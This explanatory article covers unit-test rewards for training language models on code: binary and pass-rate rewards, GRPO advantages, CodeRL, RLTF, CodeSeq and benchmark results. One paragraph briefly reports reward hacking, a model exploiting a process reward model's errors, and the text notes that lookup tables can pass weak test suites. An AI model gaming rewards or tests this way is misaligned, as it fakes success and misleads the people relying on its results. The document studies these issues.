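# Unit tests as case-by-case feedback for training language models on algorithmic problems

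## What unit tests tell a model during training

A unit test is an automatic check on a piece of software. For an algorithmic problem, it consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return for that input. A computer runs the program, compares its output with the expected one and records a pass or a failure. Programmers have used such tests since the 1960s. More recently, developers of language models have also used them for training. They have a model write several programs for one problem, run every program on the tests, and then adjust the model to make programs like the better ones more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this a standard recipe for improving the code that language models write.

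Programming contest problems suit the procedure because each has an exact statement and usually one right answer per input. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical one as an illustration. The program is given a word and must print the length of its longest stretch of consecutive letters that is not a palindrome (a palindrome reads the same in both directions), or 0 if there is no such stretch. For "hannah" the answer is 5, because the whole word is a palindrome and "hanna" is not. For "iiiiiii" the answer is 0.

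Each of those pairs is a test case, which the literature also calls a "unit test". All the test cases for one problem make up its test suite. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from coding websites, has about 21 tests per problem. Because these tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, a suite can accept a wrong program (a false positive). It can also reject a correct program (a false negative) if one of its tests is faulty.

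Comparing a program's text with a known solution works badly as a way to grade it, because two programs can differ in every line and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from their model often scored higher than right ones under BLEU, a measure of textual overlap.

### Learning from solutions and learning from results

The simplest way to teach a model to program is to show it correct programs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with pairs of a problem and a reference solution. Each training step makes the next token of the solution (a word or a fragment of one) slightly more probable, given everything before it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model Codex this way on correct standalone functions, and the share of HumanEval problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. They used tests only to filter the data. Codex wrote 100 programs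 for each candidate problem, and the researchers discarded the problem if none of the programs passed.

Le and colleagues had two complaints about training a model to match reference text. During training the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. The training objective also measures agreement with the reference text without using the tests, which determine whether the program works.

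Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model writes a complete solution, which researchers call a rollout. The computer runs the program on the test suite, and a formula turns the results into a single number, the reward. If a problem has K tests and the program passes p of them, the two usual formulas are:

binary reward = 1 if p = K, otherwise 0

pass-rate reward = p / K

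Both resemble earlier measures used to grade finished models. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) reported a "strict accuracy", which counts only programs that pass every test, and a "test case average", the mean fraction of tests passed. The average was more lenient and was meant for a time when models were so weak that strict accuracy could fail to show their progress. Chen and colleagues reported only strict accuracy.

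A reward of 0.8 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so training needs a standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the standard from the model itself. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and the method scores each one against the group:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of program i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula for σ, which divides by the group size. A_i is the advantage of program i. The update makes the program's tokens more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is stronger when A_i is further from zero. PPO, an older method, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward.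 GRPO uses the group mean instead, but this requires more attempts per problem: 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

### Four programs and five tests

Suppose the suite for the palindrome problem has five tests: "hannah" (5), "wuffuw" (5), "iiiiiii" (0), "abc" (3) and "level" (4). A model writes four programs. Program A is correct. Program B takes a shortcut by printing the length of the word if the word is not a palindrome and one less if it is, which is right except for words that repeat a single letter. Program C compares every stretch of letters with its own reversal, as A does, but its inner loop stops one position early, so it never reaches the last letter. Program D prints 0 for every input.

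| Program | hannah | wuffuw | iiiiiii | abc | level | Pass rate | Advantage (binary) | Advantage (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 ✗ | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 ✗ | 4 | 0.8 | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 0 | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 0.2 | −0.58 | −1.67 |

The binary rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Program A's normalized reward is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore discourages B and C, which each need only one small correction, as strongly as D, which ignores its input. Under the pass-rate reward, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so B and C score slightly above average and D scores far below.

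Now suppose the model never finds program A and writes a second copy of B instead. All four binary rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases "zero-variance prompts". The pass-rate reward still separates D from the other three programs. Its mean is 0.65 and its standard deviation 0.26, which gives D an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58. The problem now contributes to the update, but every program the update makes more likely is wrong. Li and colleagues found that the denser reward does not necessarily produce a better final model.

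Very easy problems also give no training signal, because when every program in a group passes, the rewards are equal under either formula. When only some pass, the passing programs all get the same advantage, even if some are clumsy. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) addresses this by having an evaluator inspect and rank the passing solutions, then shift advantage from the worse ones to the better ones while keeping the total the same.

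Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training toward problems on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With binary rewards, a lone success among sixteen programs gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Without the division, the first advantage would be less than twice the second. At least one later variant of GRPO leaves the division out for a related reason, according to *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026).

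To measure the finished model, researchers mostly use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling n programs, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no passing one. For the group with program A in it, n is 4 and c is 1, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, tends to come out too low. Either way B and C earn no credit, so a model can improve its average pass rate for a long time while its pass@k stands still.

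### The whole program and the single step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of supervising a model that reasons in writing. Outcome supervision trains the model on a judgement of the final result only, while process supervision trains it on judgements of the steps that lead there. In the paper's grade-school mathematics problems, a step was a line of the written solution. In programming, it may be a line of code, a function, or a sentence of the model's reasoning written before the code.

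Each unit test checks the whole program on one input, so a list of five test results is case-level feedback. Process supervision requires step-level feedback, which evaluates individual parts of the solution. The pass-rate reward is therefore still outcome supervision, even though it can take values between 0 and 1.

The table shows that a test result can be a poor guide to what is right or wrong in the code. Program D passes the test "iiiiiii" without doing any work, while program B, whose idea is sound, fails it. Nobody could grade individual lines of either program from that result. Program C prints 2 for "abc" instead of 3 because the bound of one loop is missing a "+ 1". More tests would show more precisely which inputs C fails on (the words that are not palindromes), but they would not locate the error in the code. A programmer can work back from the pattern of failures to the loop,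 but that reasoning comes from the programmer, not from the tests.

Standard GRPO turns this into a training problem because it gives every token in a program the same advantage. Under the binary reward in the example, the update pushes down the probability of program C's correct lines as strongly as that of its faulty line. Under the pass-rate reward, it pushes up the probability of every line, including the faulty one. Some of this should even out over many groups, since correct lines also appear in programs that pass, but Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, attribute slow training and weaker results to the lack of guidance on individual lines.

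In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compare outcome supervision with process supervision that labels steps only up to the first mistake. The two provide the same information about a correct solution. When a solution is wrong, both reveal that it contains a mistake, but only process supervision reveals where.

Step-level feedback usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. GRPO has supported these scores from the beginning. In the process version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a PRM scores every step, the method normalises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it. This version did better than the outcome version on the paper's mathematics benchmarks. The difficulty lies in getting reliable scores for each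 step rather than in using them for training. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both had to pay people to label steps.

With code, the record of a run can also help show which parts of a program deserve credit. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to write interactive web pages, traces the functions that ran during each successful action on a page. Training then reinforces the tokens of those functions more strongly when the page scores above its group and penalizes them less when it scores below. Dai and colleagues use the tests instead. They cut a program off after a given line, let the model complete it up to 20 times, and run the completed programs. If any of them passes every test, the opening lines are labeled correct, which means only that they can still lead to a working program.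 A process reward model (PRM) then learns from these labels.

A third option is to check each step separately. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model build its solution from ready-made operations and checks each one against a contract that follows from the data types it declares. The paper contrasts this with a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether a step is right and can be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit the PRM's errors. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) advise using execution results as the main reward for writing programs and step scores only as a supplement.

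### CodeRL and RLTF

Earlier work on reinforcement learning for programs had mostly kept to small special-purpose languages. *CodeRL* (2022) applied it to Python and to contest problems, with a four-level reward:

| Result of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when it runs | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes all tests | +1.0 |

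On this scale, programs B, C and D all receive −0.3, because CodeRL scored how a program failed and ignored how many tests it failed. CodeRL compared each program with a single baseline program rather than a group of rollouts. The model wrote the baseline by always picking the most probable token, and Le and colleagues subtracted the baseline's reward from each program's reward. A program that failed a test therefore counted as an improvement of 0.3 if the baseline crashed.

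A second, smaller network, the critic, was trained to predict which of the four results a program would have, and its estimate at each token set that token's weight in the update. Because the weight is a probability and so never negative, the update still pushed the probabilities of all tokens in a program in the same direction. The critic also learned only from whole-program results. The best version solved a little over 2% of the APPS test problems at pass@1.

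A year later, in *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected that a single reward for the entire program ignores that part of the code may be right. They also wanted the model to train on new programs from its latest version, whereas CodeRL had used programs collected before reinforcement learning began. Their system kept CodeRL's scale and added two kinds of feedback. The "adaptive" reward is −0.3 + 1.3 × pass rate, which gives 0.74 to programs B and C and −0.04 to D. The "fine-grained" feedback uses the error message. If the program crashes on an undefined name or an index out of range, only the line identified in the message receives a penalty of −0.3, with a multiplier so that a short line counts as much in the update as a whole program. Timeouts and runaway recursion can't be traced to a single line, so the penalty applies to the whole program. A few errors that are hard to locate,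 such as wrong indentation, receive no fine-grained penalty.

Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, and tested each version on the 5,000 test problems of APPS. Pass@1 was 1.30% with supervised training alone, 1.37% after adding CodeRL's coarse scale, 1.41% after adding the line penalties and 1.45% after adding the adaptive reward. The total gain at pass@1 is equivalent to seven or eight problems. The gain at pass@1000 is larger, from 17.80% to 19.92%. Liu and colleagues credit the line penalties with the biggest contribution. This is true at pass@5, pass@100 and pass@1000, but CodeRL's scale added more at pass@1 and pass@10.

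The change in error types is more informative than these totals. Training a second model, CodeGen, with RLTF reduced the share of programs that crashed or did not compile. The share that passed went up, but so did the share that ran and gave a wrong answer, because many of the repaired programs were still incorrect. Liu and colleagues concluded that their method handles compile and runtime errors better than semantic errors. A program produces an error message with a line number only when it fails to compile or crashes, so program C, which runs to the end and prints 2, produces none.

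## CodeSeq, a training set of number sequences turned into code problems

CodeSeq is a set of training data built from number sequences. When a language model's program gives a wrong answer without an error message, the only feedback is a failed test, so a second model reads the test and explains the mistake. The first model then rewrites its program, and the record of these attempts becomes training text for a smaller model. *Code-Driven Inductive Synthesis* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, March 2025) presented the first version, and *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) added reinforcement learning.

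CodeSeq is meant to teach inductive reasoning, the inference of a general rule from particular cases. A reader can check each line of a mathematical proof against the lines before it, but someone looking for the rule behind a sequence may try differences, then ratios, and an attempt that leads nowhere is not necessarily an error. Chen, Lei and colleagues think this is why good step-by-step training data for induction is scarce. The finished rule is much easier to check, because it has to reproduce every known term. They therefore ask for a program that returns the nth term of the sequence when given n, and they test it on terms that the problem does not reveal.

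The October paper gives two more reasons for using code. Language models handle bare numbers poorly, and many sequences have no convenient formula. For example, a few lines of code can compute the nth prime number, which has no simple formula.

The March paper describes this method as a way to add process supervision, but the tests check only the finished program, not the reasoning that led to the rule.

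### From a sequence to a tested program

The March sequences came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database that lists the terms of each sequence with a description and often a formula or a program. Rule-based filters removed entries that had too few terms, depended on other sequences or lacked mathematical or programming information. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, then planned how to turn each remaining entry into a programming problem and judged whether the entry contained enough information for every step.

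DeepSeek-V3 next wrote the problem, usually a short story whose answer is the nth term, and two example inputs with their outputs. A story that does not match its sequence would make all later tests meaningless, so the team had OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview work out the outputs from the story and the two inputs. They kept the problem only if both answers matched. This check catches many bad stories, but it also throws out sound problems that o1-preview gets wrong, and it misses mistakes that don't affect the two examples.

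Each problem also had five to seven test cases, taken from other terms of the sequence. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a program, which ran on the tests in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. If a test failed, o1-preview explained why, and DeepSeek-V3 used the explanation and the failed test to write a new version, until a program passed every test.

The result was 9,242 training samples. The first program was right 52% of the time, and corrections took 2.93 rounds on average, with a maximum of five. That average must exclude programs that needed no correction, because if 52% of the samples counted as zero rounds, the average could not exceed 2.4.

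### A correction, step by step

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 shows why a failed test can be useful. The first five terms look like doubling, or 2^(n−1), but the sixth does not fit. The record below is an invented example in the style of the dataset.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | A baker marks n points on the edge of a round cake and makes a straight cut between every two of them. No three cuts cross at the same point inside the cake. How many pieces are there? |
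| Examples | n = 1 gives 1; n = 2 gives 2 |
| First program | `return 2 ** (n - 1)` |
| Tests | n = 3: 4 ✓; n = 4: 8 ✓; n = 5: 16 ✓; n = 6: 32 instead of 31 ✗; n = 7: 64 instead of 57 ✗ |
| Explanation | Doubling fits only the first five terms. Each cut adds one piece, and each crossing of two cuts adds another. There is one cut for every two points and one crossing for every four. |
| Second program | `return 1 + comb(n, 2) + comb(n, 4)` |
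| Tests | All five ✓ |

The smaller model learns to write this whole chain of reasoning, including the wrong guess and its correction, followed by the final program. The tests show only that the first program returns 32 and 64 where it should return 31 and 57. The model that wrote the explanation supplied everything about cuts and crossings, and no test checks it. A record with a wrong explanation would still enter the dataset if the next program were right.

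The choice of tests matters too. If the suite stopped at n = 6, a program that starts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then adds up the previous five terms would pass, because it also returns 31. So would a program that lists the divisors of 496. Their seventh terms are 61 and 62, but the cake has 57 pieces. A program that stores the known terms would pass as well, which is why *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* forbids lookup tables.

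*UTMath* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a separate set of OEIS problems, uses far more tests, averaging 68 per problem. It also adds ten terms from much further along each sequence, as far as a reference program could get in ten seconds. With these terms included, the share of problems that GPT-4o solved fell from 34.95% to 26.93%. The late terms also reject programs that are correct but too slow, so not all of the programs that newly failed were wrong. Still, the drop suggests that testing only a handful of early terms is lenient.

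The story in CodeSeq makes up for some of this leniency by excluding most alternative rules, but it also makes the task less inductive. A solver who knows some geometry can derive the number of cake pieces from the story without looking at any of the terms. Chen, Lei and colleagues explain that the model writing a problem already has the mathematical description of the sequence and only needs to turn it into a story. The amount the solver has to infer therefore depends on how much of the rule the story reveals.

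### Results of the two versions

In March, the team fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B from Meta and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba on the correction records. To preserve the models' ability to follow instructions, they mixed in Tülu 3, a general training collection, with its mathematics and code removed, and gave it five times the weight of CodeSeq. No program runs during this kind of training. The models learn to imitate text that earlier test results shaped.

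The table gives the scores before and after training in both papers. The October figures are from training that included reinforcement learning. HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench test programming. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GaoKaoBench uses questions from the Chinese university entrance exam.

| Benchmark | LLaMA3-8B, March | LLaMA3-8B, October | Qwen2.5-7B, March | Qwen2.5-7B, October |
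|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 56.70 → 57.32 | 59.15 → 65.85 | 71.34 → 78.05 | 82.31 → 86.13 |
| MBPP | 63.81 → 65.79 | 63.81 → 68.45 | 71.59 → 73.93 | 71.59 → 75.49 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 11.26 → 16.14 | – | 41.97 → 43.89 |
| MMLU | 51.80 → 60.62 | 62.23 → 63.19 | 68.23 → 70.74 | 75.49 → 75.56 |
| BBH | 63.03 → 64.40 | 46.40 → 48.15 | 66.05 → 69.70 | 64.80 → 66.60 |
| GaoKaoBench | 29.64 → 29.71 | 45.80 → 45.70 | 63.29 → 63.77 | 75.75 → 77.46 |

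The largest gain in March was 8.82 points on MMLU, for LLaMA3-8B. This gain is doubtful because the untrained model scored 62.23 on the same benchmark in October, more than the trained model had scored in March, and the gain shrank to 0.96 points. Qwen's 6.71-point gain on HumanEval is doubtful for the same reason. The trained model scored 78.05 in March, but the untrained model scored 82.31 in October.

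Changes in the prompts or in how a scoring program reads the answers can shift a baseline this much. If the March setup failed to recognise many correct answers, training could raise the score just by making the answers easier for the program to read. But training on Tülu 3 alone left LLaMA3-8B at 51.91 on MMLU, so practice in following instructions was not enough, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. For benchmarks outside code, the October paper claims only that the training does no harm, and its figures support this.

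MBPP is the exception. Its baselines match in the two papers, and the scores after fine-tuning alone also match to two decimals for both models, although the October training set was different.

In the October results, Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.9 to 3.9 points on programming, and LLaMA3-8B gained 4.6 to 6.7. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gained 2 to 3 points. Chen, Lei and colleagues also say that the developers of two well-known open models, which they do not name, used the dataset and saw average gains of 2.1 points and almost 1 point on more than ten benchmarks.

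### Adding reinforcement learning

For the October version, the team collected about 270,000 sequences. Most still came from the OEIS, and the rest from Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming challenges, and Fenbi, a Chinese site for civil-service exam practice. About 20,000 problems remained after filtering and validation. The team used half of them to make fine-tuning data, with o3-mini-high, a newer OpenAI model, now writing the explanations. Only about 2,000 of those 10,000 problems led to a program that passed all its tests, so the training data favours sequences that the stronger models could already handle. The team sampled several versions of the stories and first attempts for these 2,000 or so problems, which produced 5,487 records.

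The other half supplied problems for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model about the size of those being trained, tried each problem 32 times. A problem's "solvability" is the share of the model's programs that passed all tests. The team kept 1,543 problems, nearly all with a solvability of 0.46 or less, because the models had learned less from easier ones. They write that LLaMA3-8B scored lower on new sequence problems with a limit of 0.5. However, the score they report for that limit, 41.89, is higher than the 40.35 in their main results for reinforcement learning alone.

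The reward has three levels:

reward = −1 if the answer has the wrong format

reward = 0 if the program fails any test

reward = −0.9 × log(s + ε) + 0.1 × c / m if the program passes all tests

Here s is the solvability, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when s is 0. The fine-tuning records teach the model to make up its own test cases while it reasons. In the formula, m is the number of these cases and c is the number that are correct, meaning they appear in the original sequence.

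With the natural logarithm, the first term is about 0.70 for a problem that DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 46% of the time and about 3.12 for one that it solved once in 32 attempts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels most of this extra incentive to solve hard problems, because all programs in a group belong to the same problem. If two programs in each group of eight pass and six fail, each passing program gets an advantage of 1.73, whether a pass is worth 0.70 or 3.12. Only format errors and the small second term change this advantage.

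The second term of the reward is for correct self-made cases, which are statements in the model's reasoning such as "the sixth term is 31". A computer can check these separately from the program. This is the closest that CodeSeq comes to step-level feedback, though the model earns nothing for correct cases if its final program fails. Chen, Lei and colleagues found that models that wrote more correct cases also solved more problems, but that could be because a model that understands a sequence does both well. When they removed this term from the reward, Qwen2.5-7B's score on new sequence problems dropped only from 63.36 to 62.95.

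Removing the first term instead lowered the score to 30.60, and they conclude that solvability matters more. But the first term is also the only direct reward for passing the tests. Without it, a passing program gets at most 0.1, and if all its self-made cases are wrong, it gets 0, the same as a failing program. The ordinary binary reward, also in the table, is a fairer comparison.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | New sequence problems | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
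|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.89 | 82.31 | 71.59 | 41.97 |
| Fine-tuning without corrections | 27.33 | 80.78 | 72.08 | 42.13 |
| Fine-tuning with corrections | 36.42 | 83.45 | 73.93 | 43.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 61.89 | 81.55 | 72.94 | 41.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 63.36 | 83.73 | 73.51 | 42.33 |
| Fine-tuning with corrections, then reinforcement learning, full reward | 69.55 | 86.13 | 75.49 | 43.89 |

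The binary reward alone achieves 96% of the full reward's improvement on sequence problems. The difference between them, 1.47 points, is about three of the 200 test problems. The paper also evaluates a reward called "PassRate", but this is one minus the solvability, not the fraction of tests that a program passes, so the result can't show whether partial credit for tests would have helped.

The overall gain on sequence problems is large. Qwen2.5-7B went from 26.89 to 69.55, close to the 73.20 of o3-mini-high and the 75.67 of Claude Sonnet 4. LLaMA3-8B went from 9.27 to 44.22. But the training and test problems came from the same process, so some of the improvement may be familiarity with their style.

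### Tests or teachers?

DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models are much stronger than the models trained on their records. The correction records combine filtering by tests with the stronger models' reasoning, so a small model may improve because the tests removed wrong programs or because it is imitating a stronger model, which researchers call distillation.

In March, Chen, Lei and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on a version of the data made without test cases. It scored about 0.5 to 1.5 points below the untrained model on four of the five benchmarks, and 0.11 below it on GaoKaoBench. They conclude that the data does not help without test feedback. But removing the tests also removes the stronger model's explanations of failures and the check that keeps wrong first programs out of the data. Almost half of the first programs were wrong, so the comparison can't show which of these losses mattered.

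In the October experiments, fine-tuning without the corrections barely changed the score on sequence problems, while fine-tuning with them added 9.53 points. Corrections that explained the mistake in words but left out the failed cases worked less well, so the concrete cases seem to add something to the explanations. All of these records came from stronger models, though Chen, Lei and colleagues believe that small models could produce such records too, with more attempts. Training on explanations from a model no stronger than the learner would be a good way to separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of learning from a stronger model.

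Reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence that the tests help. Stronger models wrote the problems, but the model in training wrote its own programs, and the reward came mainly from running them. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on sequence problems by more than 36 points, while fine-tuning raised it by fewer than 10. *Alien Coding* (2023) describes an older system that needed no teacher. It started from scratch on the 351,663 sequences then in the OEIS and discovered its programs without training on any that people had written.

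The benefit for ordinary programming is less certain. With the binary reward, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 1.35 points on MBPP but fell slightly on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. The full reward produced small gains on all three, and combining it with the teachers' records gave the best scores.

### Finding a rule from examples alone

If the stories give away part of the rule, a task without stories is a better test of induction. Chen, Lei and colleagues showed the models the first few terms of a sequence and asked for the next number. After training, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 17% to 38%, matching o3-mini-high, and LLaMA3-8B improved from 8% to 33%. The training appears to have taught them something about finding patterns in numbers.

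The improvement did not carry over to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how one turns into the other. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.0 before training and 0.9 after it, while o3-mini-high scored 34.5. The paper cites this gain of less than one point as a sign of generalisation, but it is very weak evidence. The result fits better with the finding in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* that fine-tuning makes models much better at inferring programs from examples, provided that the new problems are not too far from the training data. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* uses training data closer to the target puzzles. Its method, SOAR, has a model search for programs that solve ARC puzzles and turns the attempts into valid pairs of problem and solution for further training.

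Inferring a program from examples is difficult even for strong models. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave o3-mini ten input-output pairs from a hidden function. Its first program matched all ten pairs in 67.6% of cases, but only 38.9% passed a wider search for inputs on which the program and the function disagree. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on the work of a GPT-4o teacher that could see the hidden function. The share of functions that the fine-tuned model recovered rose from 19.3% to 25.3% when it was given the function's name, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% when it was not. A name like "is_palindrome" reveals much of the answer, as a CodeSeq story can.

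Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Case2Code*, had already built training data that needs neither a story nor a strong teacher model. They sampled about 2.3 million Python functions from public code and had InternLM2-7B, a fairly small model, write inputs for them. They ran the functions to get the outputs, so the outputs' correctness didn't depend on the model's ability. After they discarded unsuitable functions, such as those that return the same output for every input, 1.3 million functions remained. A model trained on this data is given some of a function's input-output pairs and learns to write the function that produced them.

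This is supervised training, as with the CodeSeq correction records, and the examples are used as the question instead of as a source of reward. When Shao and colleagues added the data to an existing set of programming instructions, LLaMA3-8B scored 64.8% on HumanEval and 71.2% on MBPP, up from 49.8% and 57.6% with the instructions alone. InternLM2-7B, which had generated the inputs, rose from 49.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval.

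They also checked whether the examples mattered or the models had just trained on more code. In a different setup, which mixed the data with ordinary text and code, LLaMA3-8B rose from 35.4% to 47.6% on HumanEval. With the functions but not their inputs and outputs, it reached only 38.4%. About three quarters of the gain therefore depended on the examples, and no stronger model had supplied explanations. In the same setup, however, the model's score on MBPP fell from 59.1% to 55.6%, and training on Case2Code data alone lowered it to 50.6%.

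## Rewarding the share of tests passed

Under the binary reward, a model learns nothing from a problem when every program in its group fails. The pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests passed, seems to solve this without running any additional tests. Several research groups adopted it for that reason, but usually as one part of a larger method, so their results could not isolate its effect. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same models under each reward and kept everything else the same.

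### One setup, two rewards

They used two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 3,521 training problems came from LiveCodeBench and from LeetCodeDataset, a collection of practice problems from the site LeetCode. The 403 test problems came from the same two sources but were newer. Each run made 768 updates. For each update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, so a run produced nearly 800,000 programs and used each problem about 14 times.

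All three models trained with GRPO. The DeepSeek model also trained with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which scores each program against the rest of its group:

A_i = r_i − (mean reward of the other programs in the group)

Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the average scores on the test problems, in percent.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
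|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster with the pass-rate reward early in training, but the binary reward caught up. By the end, pass@1 was nearly the same under both rewards except for Qwen3-4B, which scored 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward. The pass-rate reward also led to lower pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each model wrote 16 programs per test problem, so pass@16 is the share of problems it solved at least once. Two points are about eight problems.

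Gaps of this size can arise by chance. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports three runs of similar training with the same group size and temperature, and their final scores were 19.87, 21.58 and 23.00. The four pass@16 results are all in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they are not independent because they share test problems. The figures are stronger evidence of no benefit than of harm.

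The two rewards also led to success on nearly the same problems. With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, both versions solved 2,650 of the training problems and both failed on 774. Another 52 were solved only with the binary reward, and 45 only with the pass-rate reward. This suggests that partial credit rarely helps the model solve problems that it fails to solve with the binary reward. On the test set, 15 problems were solved only with the binary reward and 8 only with the pass-rate reward. If each of these 23 problems were equally likely to favor either reward, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

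The early lead was smaller under RLOO, and Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is the reason. This division turns even tiny differences in pass rate into full-size updates, whether or not the differences mean anything. Suppose four programs pass 80%, 80%, 80% and 82% of the tests. Under GRPO, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values as under the binary reward if only the last one were correct. Under RLOO, it gets 0.02 and the others get −0.007.

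Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gives harder tests more weight. They had three models of different strength attempt each problem, and they sorted its tests into easy, medium and hard according to how often the programs passed them. This version reached 40.4 at pass@1 and 55.3 at pass@16, slightly worse than the plain pass-rate reward. It imitates a reward that Xiaomi used for its MiMo models, but Xiaomi has not published all the details, so it may not be a faithful copy. (VeRPO, another reward that gives hard tests more weight, computes its weights differently.)

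The other refinement uses the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6 and 57.8, practically the same as with the binary reward alone.

### Other comparisons

An earlier experiment at the French company Mistral had a similar outcome. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 24 billion parameters for 250 updates under each reward. Their system discards groups of programs whose rewards are too uniform to be useful, and it discarded only a third as much data with the pass-rate reward. Training was faster, but the model's final score on LiveCodeBench was 2% lower. They suspect that partial rewards can give a false signal about incorrect programs.

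*Klear-Reasoner* found the opposite. Its model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench with the pass-rate reward and 59.2 with an all-or-nothing reward. But training lasted only 100 updates, which may be too few for the all-or-nothing reward to catch up. The paper also found faulty tests in public training data. A single faulty test can reduce the all-or-nothing reward to 0 for every correct program, while it lowers the pass rate only a little, so the pass-rate reward may have had an advantage that it would not have with clean tests. The paper also cites the higher average reward during training, but this is weak evidence because partial credit raises the average even if the programs stay the same.

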